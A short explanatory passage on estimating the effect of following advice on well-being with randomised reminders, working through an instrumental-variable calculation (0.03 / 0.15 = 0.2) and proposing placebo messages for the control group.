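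To test whether following the advice improves well-being, researchers could send reminders to a random half of participants. Suppose the reminders raise the share of that half who follow the advice from 60% to 75%, and raise the half's average well-being score by 0.03. If reminders affect well-being only by getting more people to follow the advice, then following it raised the scores of the people who did so because of the reminders by an average of 0.03 / 0.15 = 0.2. Reminders could also improve well-being by making people feel cared for, so the other half should get equally friendly messages that don't mention the advice.
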